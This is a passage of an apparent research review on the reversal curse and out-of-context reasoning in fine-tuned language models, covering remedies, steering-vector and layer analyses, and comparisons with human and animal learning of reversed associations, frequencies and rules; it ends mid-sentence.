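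To test the idea, the researchers redesigned the model to predict an internal representation of the answer instead of the answer's name, which forces it to use the same representation for a person in both roles. The redesigned model could reverse many of the facts. As the entanglement account predicts, it did worse when more people shared each part of a name, and when the network had more layers through which errors could build up. It improved further when the researchers added a component that gives each name something close to its own storage slot. That component did not help an ordinary transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the more basic obstacle.

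These experiments used small networks and artificial names, and the new design worked only because the researchers knew in advance where in the network to find each person's representation. The experiments show that binding can cause a reversal failure, which makes it a reasonable, though not yet established, explanation for the reversal curse in large models.

### Remedies

An early remedy was to train on text backwards as well as forwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the word order of each training document but kept names intact, so that a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth would begin with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and end with "Cruise". On a test with artificial names, ordinary training scored 0% and this method scored 100%. When the researchers also reversed the words within names, accuracy was 95.8% for two-word names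 but only 2% for five-word names.

The method has limits. A model trained this way on invented biographies could name a person 99% of the time when given all six of their details, but almost never when given only a birth date. With a model of 1.4 billion weights and ordinary pretraining text, the method raised the share of celebrities the model could identify when given a parent from 0.9% to only 3.6%.

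Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples without using any reversed text. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, the model learned that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. The last two statements add no information about who married whom, and no training example gave Bob's name as the cue for Alice's. When asked for Bob's wife, the model was still right about half the time, while a model trained only on the husbands' names stayed near 0%.

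The researchers connect this to out-of-context reasoning. A model that learns that two people live in Japan and that one of them speaks Japanese may infer that the other does too. Similarly, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, so what the model has learned about the wife of one can carry over to the other. Ma and colleagues proved that the two tasks are equivalent for a simplified one-layer transformer.

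The result depended heavily on wording and name length. Replacing "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with the plainer "the name of Alice is Alice" brought accuracy back to zero. Models also tended to copy the name in the question and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. As the binding explanation would suggest, accuracy fell with longer names, from nearly 100% when each name was a single token to about 50% with two tokens and 10% with three.

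A more general approach is to hide words in the training text and have the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two versions. In the first, the model can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas an ordinary language model sees only the words before it. In the second, an ordinary language model reads the sentence with gaps and then writes it out in full. The models trained on most facts in both directions and were tested on facts they had seen in only one. The table shows how often they could produce the first item of a fact when given the second.

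| Test | Using words on both sides | Copy with gaps, then full sentence | Either method, first item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models given standard training scored near 0% on all three tests. The two methods aren't directly comparable on the last two tests, because the researchers used an older model, BERT-Large, for one method and Gemma 3 4B for the other.

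The last column supports the explanation based on one-way updates. In that version, the researchers never hid the first item of a fact, so the models never had to predict it from the rest, and they could not reverse any of the facts. In the other versions, the models practiced the same kind of prediction during training that the test required.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the repaired models treat the two directions as one fact. They recorded the models' internal activity during forward and reverse questions, and found that the patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They then trained a simple classifier on the differences between patterns, to distinguish reversals from pairs of separate facts. For Gemma, it could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the other method, it confused reversals mainly with pairs of facts about the same item.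 The results suggest that these models store each fact twice, although the classifier could detect only linear patterns and may have missed a more complicated link.

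## How can the same training produce both results?

The most likely reason is that fine-tuning mainly changes what a model does when it reads a particular name. A question about the hidden city contains the codename, so what the model has learned about it can affect the answer. A reversed question about an invented celebrity leaves out the name because the name is the answer. It could also matter that the model already knows Paris, and that pretraining has taught it many ways of using facts about places. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that separates these three explanations.

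### Linking a codename to a familiar concept

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 can estimate how far Paris is from Sydney, and it can name the country Paris is in and the food people eat there. Some pattern of internal activity must therefore represent Paris, and later parts of the network must be able to use that pattern to answer many kinds of question. At this stage, "City 50337" activates the pattern only weakly, if at all, and it also weakly activates the patterns for other cities.

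Suppose the model trains on a document that puts City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. A slightly stronger link between the codename and Paris would make that distance more probable, so training strengthens the link. It also strengthens the links to London and Brussels, which are about as far from Sydney, but distances to other cities fit Paris better, so after thousands of documents the link to Paris is the strongest. Once the codename produces the Paris pattern, the parts of the network that turn Paris into "France" or a French dish can work unchanged.

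If this account is right, "reasoning" may be too strong a word, because the model never works through the distances as a person would, and each training step makes only a small correction. Evans's definition of out-of-context reasoning doesn't settle whether the word applies. Training still has to identify one city from thousands of inexact distances, but the accumulated corrections could do that without anything like a chain of thought.

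### The steering vectors in Gemma

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this account in Gemma 3 12B, the open model in which they reproduced the city and function results. Their best method trained a small addition to one layer. If h is the internal activity that reaches the addition, its contribution is proportional to

Δ(h) = BAh,

where A and B are tables of numbers that training adjusts. The tables were large enough to push the model's activity in up to 64 independent directions, depending on the text. The researchers recorded the contribution at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the city, function and risk tasks, nearly all of these contributions lay along one line, so that

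Δ(h) ≈ c(h)v.

Here v is a fixed direction, and c(h) is a single number that sets the size and sign of the addition along v. The learned addition was therefore close to a steering vector.

The researchers then extracted v and used it in place of the addition. For the function 3x + 2, this worked in early layers, though less reliably than the addition. They also trained steering vectors directly, without changing the model's weights. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the codename. These vectors did at least as well as the trained additions, so adding a single vector at a codename can be enough for Gemma to identify what the codename stands for and answer other questions about it.

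Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the hidden concept and uses it for many tasks, so training only has to steer the model's activity towards it. Their clearest support comes from the risk task. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, although "clarinet" was also among them. The directions learned for cities and functions did not correspond to any recognisable words.

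Two results complicate the account. One is that Gemma failed on cities and functions when the researchers trained additions in every layer. Training had more freedom in this setup, but it didn't find the simple solution that was available. We can therefore use the account to explain how a model succeeds, but not to predict when it will.

One way to make "City 12345" act like London is to subtract the model's activity for the codename from its average activity for "London" and add the difference in an early layer. This works well. But for functions, the vectors that training produced pointed in very different directions from vectors computed this way, and training again from a different random start produced another direction.

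Vectors that look different can still have the same effect if later layers respond to only part of each one. Suppose the later layers read the direction u as "London", and two training runs produce

v₁ = u + 5w₁ and v₂ = u + 5w₂,

where u, w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Both vectors push equally far towards London, yet their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04. This is only a possible explanation. The learned vectors might instead lead to the right answers without using the model's ordinary representation of London at all.

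### How a new fact reaches other questions

If fine-tuning supplies only a link, the ability to use that link must come from pretraining. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) examined how this works in OLMo-7b, an open model. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model could complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese".

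The researchers divide the work of answering the question among three groups of components. The first detects John Doe in the question. The second contains the changed weights, which map John Doe to Tokyo. The third, which fine-tuning has not significantly changed, maps Tokyo to Japanese. The researchers call the first and third groups, which query the new fact and process the result, "extractive structures".

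They also tested new facts that put the invented name at the end, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe". They then asked the model for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. To answer, the model had to combine a fact from its earlier training, that the temple is in Tokyo, with the new fact that Tokyo's mayor is John Doe.

To find where the model stored the facts, the researchers kept some of its 32 layers fixed during training. They scored each version by counting the wrong answers it assigned a higher probability than the right one, so 0 is a perfect score.

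| Layers that could not change | Language spoken in John Doe's city | Mayor of the city with the temple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

As long as some layers could change, the model recalled the new facts perfectly. But it could combine them with older knowledge only if it had stored them in the right layers. A new fact that comes first in the chain has to be in the earlier layers, so that later layers can use the result, while one that comes second has to be in the last few layers. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also found that a model can recall a fine-tuned fact in two ways, by adding the information while it reads a name or by retrieving it at the last word before the answer.

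Feng and colleagues suggest that models develop extractive structures when they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already stored. If a model has stored the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, retrieving it can help the model predict a later sentence about John Doe speaking Japanese. If the sentence about Japanese comes first, the model has no such fact to retrieve and can only memorise the sentence.

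The researchers tested this with an invented rule that paired cities with random animals, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on "dax" facts before their "wug" consequences, or on both mixed together, could usually apply the rule to new people. Models that saw all the consequences first did much worse, although they had learned the same sentences equally well. These models still improved slightly, and the researchers can't explain why.

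A second test moved the new skill into another copy of the model. The researchers measured how the weights changed while the model learned the consequences, then added that change to a copy trained on different "dax" facts:

W_graft = W_other facts + (W_facts and consequences − W_facts).

The copy's average score on the consequences of its own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13 (lower is better). The score was 8.38 when the researchers instead transferred the change from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts. The first model had therefore learned a rule it could apply to other facts, although the transfer also carried over some memorised consequences.

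Even with the right structures, models answered the combined questions correctly only when trained at certain learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. This result, like the Gemma results, makes it risky to treat one failed training run as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### When existing knowledge helps

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied which existing facts a model can build on. They started from relations the models knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random label, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then trained the models on sentences about an invented novel in which each place has an animal emblem. If the emblem of Paris is a crab, a model that has learned the pattern should also choose a crab for Munich, even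 though Munich is not in the training sentences.

Before this training, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could identify the original answers, such as continents, from a model's activity as the model read the place names. Across 70 relations, the better the classifier did, the better the new labels carried over to places left out of training. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 open models. It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

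A model can therefore recall a fact without being able to use it to learn something new. The models' errors also support this. When a model wrongly gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, Asia was more likely to be among the classifier's top answers than among the original model's. This is a correlation between relations, so it doesn't prove that a more readable format causes better learning, but it makes it more plausible that pretraining supplies the necessary structure.

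A simplified calculation shows how such learning can spread to Munich and still not work in reverse. Suppose that training changes only the network's last step, which turns internal activity into a score for each possible answer. If h_Paris is the activity after a question about Paris, and h_x is the activity after some other question x, training on "Paris, crab" changes the score of answer y to question x by

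Δscore(y | x) = η × [1 if y = crab, otherwise 0, minus p(y | Paris)] × (h_Paris · h_x),

where η sets the size of the step. The last term is large if the two questions produce similar activity, as questions about Paris and Munich might. The term in square brackets is positive only for "crab". A question about Munich therefore becomes more likely to get the answer "crab", but nothing teaches the model to answer "Paris" when asked which place has the crab. Real fine-tuning changes earlier layers too, so the calculation illustrates the asymmetry without proving that large models must have it.

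### Inverting a function

In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 could also find an input to a hidden function when given the output, which looks like an exception to the reversal curse. In the inversion test, the model might be told that qwyxbb(n) = −76 and asked for a possible value of n. If qwyxbb subtracts 1, the answer is −75. When several inputs were valid, any of them counted as correct. For example, if a function divides by 3 and rounds down, 18, 19 and 20 are all correct answers for an output of 6.

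Treutlein and colleagues offer two reasons why the curse may not apply. The model is learning simple functions rather than arbitrary connections between unfamiliar things, and it can use what it learned about inverting functions during pretraining. Once it has linked qwyxbb to "subtract 1", it can get from −76 back to −75 by ordinary arithmetic.

Both reasons are plausible, and a third is that the inversion question still contains the codename. The question swaps the function's input and output, but the model can start from "qwyxbb" as it did in training. The equivalent of a reversed celebrity question would give the function and ask for its codename.

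The researchers ran a test of this kind, described in an appendix. They gave GPT-3.5 a definition such as "lambda n: n + 5", Python for a function that adds 5, and asked which of five codenames it matched. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They report that models could do this, but they show the score only as a bar on a chart, with no number. A similar test asked which of five codenamed cities was in France, and they plotted its score the same way.

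Coins and Parity Learning had comparable tests. In Coins, the model had to choose which of four coins to flip to get heads or tails, and GPT-4 did well. In Parity Learning, the model had to pick a variable with a given value, 1 or 0, from four named in the prompt. Two of the four were always correct answers, and GPT-3.5 beat the baseline.

In all four tests, the possible codenames were in the prompt. The model could start from each one, recall what it stood for and check whether it matched. The same shortcut may explain why models do better on reversed celebrity questions when they can choose from a list. The four tests therefore don't show that a model can recall a codename that isn't in the prompt when given the function or city it stands for.

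### One hidden city in both directions

The difference is easiest to see with a steering vector trained for City 50337. Let h be the model's activity when it reads the codename, v the vector, and F the rest of the network. Training adjusts v so that F(h + v) gives the right distances. If F processes h + v as it would Paris, the model can also answer "Which city is City 50337?" and name a common food there, although the training documents included neither task.

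Wang and colleagues added their directly trained vectors for cities only at the codename. The question "Which codename is Paris?", with no list of options, doesn't contain the codename, so the model would never add v and would calculate exactly as it did before training. It could produce "50337" only by luck, out of 100,000 possible five-digit codes. The researchers did not report running this test, but the result follows from how they used the vector.

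With five codenames listed, the model could find the right one. It would add the vector for each codename as it read the list. One of those vectors should resemble Paris, and the model would only have to match it to the question.

Ordinary fine-tuning is less clear-cut, because changed weights can affect any text. Even so, the GPT-3.5 training data never required the model to retrieve a codename from a description of the place. The researchers trained the model only on its replies, and replies to distance questions contained just a distance. Some replies about directions included the codename, as in "City 50337 is North of Kinshasa", but the model could copy it from the question.

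### Three possible explanations

The same-cue explanation is that a model can use what it learned if the question leads it back to the cue from training. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023) argues similarly that the curse reflects how models look up knowledge, not a failure of reasoning. The name "Tom Cruise" calls up many facts because predicting text about him often requires them. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" appears much less often, so learning what should follow it does little to improve a model's predictions. Yet GPT-3.5 could easily name her son when the prompt stated that she was Cruise's mother.

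The known-answer explanation is that models can produce an answer they already represent, such as Paris, but not an arbitrary new name. The ready-made-skill explanation is that a model succeeds only if pretraining has already taught it how to get from the new fact to the answer. Treutlein and colleagues give two reasons for function inversion, which roughly correspond to these explanations.

The table shows what each explanation implies for tests in which the models had to answer without written reasoning. The last three columns are inferences from the explanations as worded here, not predictions the researchers made.

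| Task | Cue in the question | Required answer | Result | Same cue predicts | Known answer predicts | Ready-made skill predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a hidden city | Codename | Familiar city | 56% correct | Success | Success | Success |
| Invert a hidden function | Codename and output | Number | Above baseline | Success | Success | Success |
| Choose a function's codename | Definition and five codenames | Listed codename | Success, no figure given | Success | Failure | Success |
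| Name a celebrity, in the trained order | Description | Invented name | 96.7% correct | Success | Failure | Success |
| Name the mayor of the city with a temple | Temple | Invented name | Average of 1.8 wrong answers ranked higher, against 9.5 before training | Success, if the model gets to the city | Failure | Success |
| Name a celebrity, in the reverse order | Description | Invented name | 0.0% correct | Failure | Failure | Unclear |
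| Reverse facts about people with one-symbol names | One person's symbol | Another's symbol | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.975 | Failure | Unclear | Success |
| Give the codename for Paris, with no list | "Paris" | Codename | Not tested | Failure | Failure | Unclear |

The known-answer explanation fits the evidence worst. In the experiment by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 produced an invented name almost every time when the training text put the description first. The mayor test is stronger evidence, because the model had to produce an invented name in response to a clue that the new fact didn't mention. A model can therefore answer with a new name if it has been trained to produce that name from a suitable cue.

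Familiarity may still help in another way, because a model has already learned many uses for a familiar concept. Linking a codename to Paris would let the model use what it already knows about the city's country, language and cuisine. Park's networks had no such knowledge to draw on for their imaginary cities.

The same-cue explanation does better, but it can't account for Wang and Sun's small transformers, which could reverse facts about people with one-symbol names. It also needs a fairly loose definition of "the same cue". The emblem experiment tested places that had no emblem in training, and the mayor test mentioned a temple instead of Tokyo. It is reasonable to say that Munich produces activity similar to what Paris produces, and that mentioning the temple leads the model to Tokyo. But if every question the model answers correctly counts as leading back to the old cue, the explanation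 predicts nothing.

The ready-made-skill explanation has a similar problem with the celebrity reversals. Models can reverse a fact in the context almost perfectly, so in one sense they have the skill, but they may lack the separate skill of retrieving a fact from the weights when the question supplies only its second half. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 both orders of 30 other facts, which could have taught it this skill, but it still failed. For comparison, Feng and colleagues taught their models the "dax" rule with 80 people.

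A combination of the same-cue and ready-made-skill explanations fits the evidence best. The cue determines whether the learned change affects the calculation, and skills from pretraining determine what the model can do with that change. The hidden-city questions provide the cue and rely on skills the model already has, whereas the reversed celebrity questions lack at least the cue. Similarly, Coda-Forno and colleagues' repaired models could reverse a fact only if training had sometimes made them predict its first item. However, it is easy to fit an explanation to known results, and these results come from different models, datasets and scoring methods.

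### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could run a better test by starting from the hidden-city experiment and asking the model "Which codename is Paris?" without listing any codenames. They could then change one condition at a time. For each of the three explanations, the table shows which changes should help if only that one is right.

| Change | Same cue | Known answer | Ready-made skill |
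|---|---|---|---|
| Use familiar words, such as "otter", as codenames | No effect | Improvement | No effect |
| Add documents that give the codename after a description of Paris | Improvement | No effect | No effect |
| First teach the model to retrieve codenames for other cities | No effect | No effect | Improvement |

The added documents should describe Paris by its landmarks without naming it, so that the model can't memorise the answer to the test question. The lessons about other cities should follow the order that worked for Feng and colleagues. The model would first learn the distances for those cities, then practise giving their codenames, and only then see the distances for City 50337.

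Each change can be present or absent, which makes eight versions. Running all eight would show whether two conditions have to hold together, as the existing results suggest. Repeating them with single-token codenames would also help, because Wang and Sun found that names made of shared parts can by themselves prevent reversal. Besides counting correct answers, researchers should compare the probability of the right codename with those of the other trained codenames, since a model could learn part of the reverse link without ever answering correctly.

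## Would a person do better or worse on the same material?

People did better than fine-tuned models in what seems to be the only study that trained both on the same sentences, and the models failed completely on reversed statements. Nobody seems to have run a similar study with a hidden fact, such as the city behind a codename, but psychology research on how people learn frequencies, functions and separate facts gives some idea of how people would do.

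### A chess ranking for people and models

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, made up rankings of five famous Americans by chess ability: Einstein, Elvis Presley and the presidents Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy. Learners saw only sentences about neighbours in a ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and had to learn whether each was true or false. Each of the four neighbouring pairs had one sentence with "better" and one with "worse", and both sentences named the two people in the same order. The test covered all ten pairs in both orders, so learners had to reverse some comparisons and link others into a chain.

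Seventy-two people recruited online practised the eight sentences 20 times each, with feedback and breaks for simple arithmetic. By the end, 54 of them reliably judged the sentences correctly, and the analysis included only these 54. The researchers also fine-tuned three open models from 2023 and 2024 (DeepSeek 67B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) on the same sentences. Every training run ended with perfect accuracy on these sentences, compared with about 97% for the 54 people. The table shows average accuracy on the test, where guessing would give 50%.

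| Learners | Einstein ranked above Presley | Presley ranked above Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| People who had learned the sentences | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 79% | 73% |

People were accurate on every type of question, but the models were at chance on reversed statements. The overall scores also imply how well the models did on pairs that were not neighbours. Of the 40 test statements, eight came from training, eight were reversals and 24 were about other pairs. If the models got all of the first eight right and half of the reversals, their average on the other 24 was

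(0.785 × 40 − 8 − 4) / 24 ≈ 81%

when Einstein was above Presley, and about 71% when he was below. These questions should have been harder, since each required at least one reversal as well as a chain of comparisons. The models did best on the pair at the two ends of the ranking, and Han and McClelland suspect that the ends are easier to learn. A model might get that pair right by learning that one name tends to win and the other to lose, without linking any comparisons.

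A missing cue can't fully explain the failure on reversed statements. In the celebrity experiments, the reversed question left out the name the model had trained on. Here the question included both names, in the opposite order, and the model only had to answer "true" or "false".

The comparison favoured people in some ways. The researchers excluded the quarter of participants who had not learned the sentences, and the rest could think for as long as they liked before answering, while the fine-tuned models answered immediately. People and models saw only one wording of each sentence. This is a fair test of learning from the same material, but models usually generalise better from varied wordings.

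Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influenced people less than they influenced models, but the evidence is thin. Putting Presley above Einstein lowered people's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and the fine-tuned models' by 5.8. Only the models' drop was statistically significant, but there were far more training runs than people.

### People who built a ranking

After the test, participants wrote down the ranking and said how much they had kept a ranking in mind. The researchers classed 29 of the 54 as "rankers" during the learning stage because they reported doing so "quite a bit" or "a great deal", though nobody had told them to. By the test, the number of rankers had risen to 37.

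Rankers scored about 10 percentage points higher than non-rankers and were almost perfect on every type of question. They took about as long to answer new comparisons as practised ones. Non-rankers were slower on reversed statements and on most of those that required a chain, which suggests that they recalled the separate sentences and worked out the answer when asked. The classification relies on people's own reports, so some may have said they used a ranking because they found the task easy.

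The fine-tuned models remembered the sentences better than people did but made less use of them. The researchers also tested whether the models could use the sentences in context, by giving them five copies of each sentence with the answers. The models did better than after fine-tuning but worse than people. Even with written reasoning, they were less accurate on some of the chains when Presley was above Einstein.

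Llama 3.1 70B did much better when given either the ranking as a single line, from best to worst, or only the sentences needed for each question. It was almost perfect with the ranking and about as good as people with the selected sentences. It wrote about the same amount of reasoning for every question when it had the ranking, but more for longer chains when it had separate sentences. The model could therefore use a ranking as well as a person could, but it didn't make one from the sentences.

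### Could a person tell the coins apart?

In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans argued that people would find the coin task hard. He said that someone who saw one flip a day for 100 days "just wouldn't be able to" tell whether the coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time.

Even someone who kept a perfect count would be wrong about 12% of the time after 100 flips, by the same calculation as for the models' coins. If their memory of the count were also typically off by 10 flips, they would be wrong about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had an easier task in one respect, because they trained on 1,500 flips of each coin.

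People are quite good at remembering how often things happen, even when they have no reason to try. In *The processing of frequency information by adults* (Attig and Hasher, 1980), people heard a list in which 30 words occurred between zero and seven times each. Groups with average ages of 22, 43 and 68 were equally sensitive to the differences, and knowing about the test in advance didn't help. *Truly incidental encoding frequency information* (Hasher, Zacks and colleagues, 1987) describes four experiments that disguised the task as something else, such as solving anagrams. People could still judge how often the items had appeared.

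Based on results like these, Hasher and Zacks (1984) argued in *Automatic processing of fundamental information* that people record frequency automatically, and that age, ability and practice usually make no difference. Others dispute this. *Misjudging Situational Frequency* cites many experiments in which people's estimates depended on whether they had been trying to learn.

Alba, Chromiak and colleagues (1980), in *Automatic encoding of category size information*, came close to testing whether people can infer a hidden fact. They showed adults members of various categories without naming the categories. The adults could later estimate how often each category had come up, even though they had not been told to keep track. For example, someone who had read "trout" and "salmon" at different points in a list would have some idea of how many fish it contained. As with the coins, no single item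 gave the answer. However, each word's category was obvious, so people only had to infer the number.

People can also estimate probabilities from a sequence of events. In *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, 18 people watched a sequence of two stimuli whose probabilities changed without warning. Every 12 to 18 stimuli, they estimated the chance of each one coming next. Their estimates followed the true probabilities, and were even closer to the best estimates possible from what they had seen. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, people watched lightning strike one of two rods 200 times, then predicted 200 more strikes. The hidden probability ranged from 5% to 95%, and people predicted a rod more often when its probability was higher.

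Neither result shows that one person could reliably tell 70% from 80%, because the average across many people can rise smoothly even if each person is often wrong. *Further perceptions of probability*, in which people estimated the share of blue rings in a box from one draw at a time, found that accurate updating depended on what people knew about the task and how they had to respond.

All of these experiments presented events in quick succession. Evans may be right about one flip a day, but people would probably do better than he suggests if they saw the flips in one sitting.

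### Finding a rule from single examples

People can also learn a function from separate examples, but many don't. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997, *Extrapolation*) taught people to match pairs of bar lengths related by a linear, exponential or quadratic function. The participants could then make predictions well outside the range they had practised.

McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, asked students to study an imaginary organism from Mars that absorbs one element and releases another. On each trial, a student saw the amount absorbed, predicted the amount released and then saw the correct answer. The hidden rule linking the two amounts was V-shaped, or an upside-down V in one sample. Students trained on 20 different inputs, ten times each, and some students in the first sample got extra practice. The test used inputs outside the training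 range.

A student who had only memorised examples could answer with the output for the nearest familiar input, and would be off by 34.7 on average. McDaniel and colleagues counted students as having found the rule if their error was significantly smaller than that.

| Students | Found the rule | Memorised examples | Did not learn the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 in a chemistry course | 50% | 26% | 23% |
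| 77 in a first laboratory study | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| 157 in a second laboratory study | 36% | 36% | 24% |

The remaining students did not complete the study. Across the three samples, 141 of 342 students (41%) found the rule. The standard was fairly low, because a student could meet it without being able to write the function down. GPT-3.5 could write down most of the simple functions it had trained on, but it had thousands of examples of each, and a function like x − 1 is much simpler than a V-shaped one.

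GPT-3.5 usually couldn't name the functions in the mixtures it had learned to predict. About a third of these students also predicted the practised examples well without working out the underlying rule, although the students' rule was harder.

These students are not necessarily less able. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, Herzog and Goldwater (2025) gave people five learning tasks and three tests of working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. People who looked for a rule in one task tended to do so in others, but this tendency was unrelated to their working memory. Earlier studies had found a link, so the question isn't settled. Herzog and Goldwater describe rule learners as people who actively compare one trial with another, much as the rankers did with the chess sentences.

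People also do better when they can see all the examples together. *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* compared people who saw examples one at a time with people who saw them all at once. People who see them one at a time tend to expect a straight line and struggle with anything else, while people looking at a scatter plot can discover complicated curves. The paper attributes the difference to the availability of the data. On most of the hidden-fact tasks, GPT-3.5 did worse when it could see all the examples together.

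### Joining facts read separately

Varga and Bauer (2017), in *Young adults self-derive and retain new factual knowledge through memory integration*, ran a human version of the two-hop test. Participants read a list of facts, one word at a time, under the pretext that the study was about memory for different subjects. The list included "A popular sculpture made from a urinal is called Fountain" and, two to four sentences away, "Duchamp's most well-known work is named Fountain". After a five- to ten-minute break, they had to complete "Duchamp's most popular work consisted of a …".

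In the larger of two experiments, 117 young adults answered 50% of such questions correctly, with individual scores from 3% to 93%. A week later they could still answer 42%. In the other experiment, people did much worse when they had read only one of the two facts, so prior knowledge can't explain most of the correct answers. Participants who had noticed that some facts were related did better.

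In *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task to test the effects of mild electrical brain stimulation. The two groups that received only fake stimulation averaged 12.4 and 14.4 out of 30 (41% and 48%). In the first experiment, participants who noticed the connections averaged 16.3, compared with 11.5 for those who didn't. People with lower IQs also tended to score lower, with correlations between IQ and score of 0.63 and 0.51 in the two experiments.

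These scores look far better than those of the four models Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested. Those models scored at chance when they had to combine two invented facts without writing anything down, even though they had read each fact in 30 wordings and people read theirs only once. Varga and Bauer's questions also required a reversal. Both sentences about the sculpture end with "Fountain", so a person who starts from Duchamp has to go from "Fountain" back to the urinal.

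However, the people had several advantages. Their facts were real, and in the larger experiment they said they already knew roughly a fifth of them. They had unlimited time to answer, and averaged 4.5 seconds for right answers and 13.5 for wrong ones. They also read the two facts within a few sentences of each other, so they may have connected them while reading. The fairest comparison may be with models that saw both facts in the same training document. Llama 3 8B also did better than chance in that setting. A stricter human test would put days between the two facts.

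### Do people learn in both directions?

Evans has suggested, very speculatively, that people also learn in only one direction. Most of us can't recite a poem backwards, and we find it much harder to say the alphabet backwards than to count down from ten, which we have practised. On this view, people can reverse most facts because they think about them briefly when they learn them. Someone learning Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house", which in effect gives them training data in both orders.

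A poem may be a poor guide to how people learn facts, because each word in it has one neighbour before and another after. Someone trying to recall the line before may think of the next one instead. Pairs of items avoid this problem, and Han and McClelland note that psychologists have studied at length whether people can recall them backwards. Han and McClelland expected people to be able to reverse simple comparisons, but thought this needed testing because human learning can be fragile.

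The comparison with monkeys gives clearer evidence. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, taught 31 people and two macaques to associate pictures with spoken sounds. The picture always came first in two of the four pairs, and the sound came first in the other two. After three days, the researchers scanned the participants' brains while presenting correct and incorrect pairs in both orders. A stronger response to an incorrect pair would show that the brain had expected the correct one.

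The people's brains responded more strongly to incorrect pairs in both orders, with no significant difference between the two orders. The macaques needed two more weeks of training, with about 960 presentations of each pair, before their brains showed this response, and then only in the order they had learned. A second experiment, with 23 people and three macaques, used pictures and abstract shapes and gave the macaques larger rewards for some pairs. The macaques learned faster but still didn't reverse the pairs.

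After the second experiment, people also rated how familiar the pairs seemed. Reversed correct pairs and incorrect pairs had each made up only 10% of trials, but people rated the reversed pairs much more familiar and seemed to remember seeing them. They rated the reversed pairs slightly less familiar than correct pairs in the original order, which had been far more common.

This test resembles the one in which GPT-3, given an invented celebrity's description, assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Both tests can detect a trace of the reversed link without requiring the person or model to produce the answer. The people in the scanner showed a clear difference after seeing each pair only 24 times in training.

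Deliberate repetition could explain the adults' results, since they had three days to think about the pairs, but it is a less likely explanation for babies. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe earlier work in which eight-month-old infants reversed associations spontaneously, and a study of brain activity that found signs of the same ability at four to five months. Infants that young can't repeat "casa, house" to themselves, although their brains might replay both orders automatically. If so, people would still learn in one direction at a time, but learning the other would take no effort.

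Other animals mostly fail to reverse pairs they have learned. In one study, 20 baboons learned pairs of shapes to over 80% accuracy, then scored 54% when the order was reversed, where guessing gives 50%. A few animals have succeeded, including a well-trained sea lion and a beluga whale. The sample of monkeys is small, but on the existing evidence, a model that can't reverse a pair is more like a monkey than a slow human learner.

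### A hidden-fact test for people and models

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compared how people and models learn rules. Models fine-tuned on people's answers gave probabilities that rose and fell much as people's average accuracy did during learning, even on examples left out of the tuning. Models tuned on the correct answers matched people less well. This shows that a model can learn to imitate human learners, but not that it would learn as they do from the same evidence.

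The coin task would be a better first choice than the hidden city task for a direct comparison. It needs no special knowledge, and we know how well a perfect counter would do. In the hidden city task, one person would need 35 hours to read the 25,225 statements used to train GPT-3.5, at five seconds each. Most people also have little idea how far Paris is from Sydney, so they might fail because they don't know enough geography.

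Each participant could watch 200 flips of each of four named coins, which is enough for a perfect counter to tell 70% from 80% about 95% of the time. At three seconds per flip, this would take 40 minutes in total, or four minutes a day for ten days. Models would train on the same 800 records, one flip per document, and on larger sets to show how much more data they need. Several comparisons would then separate learning from other differences:

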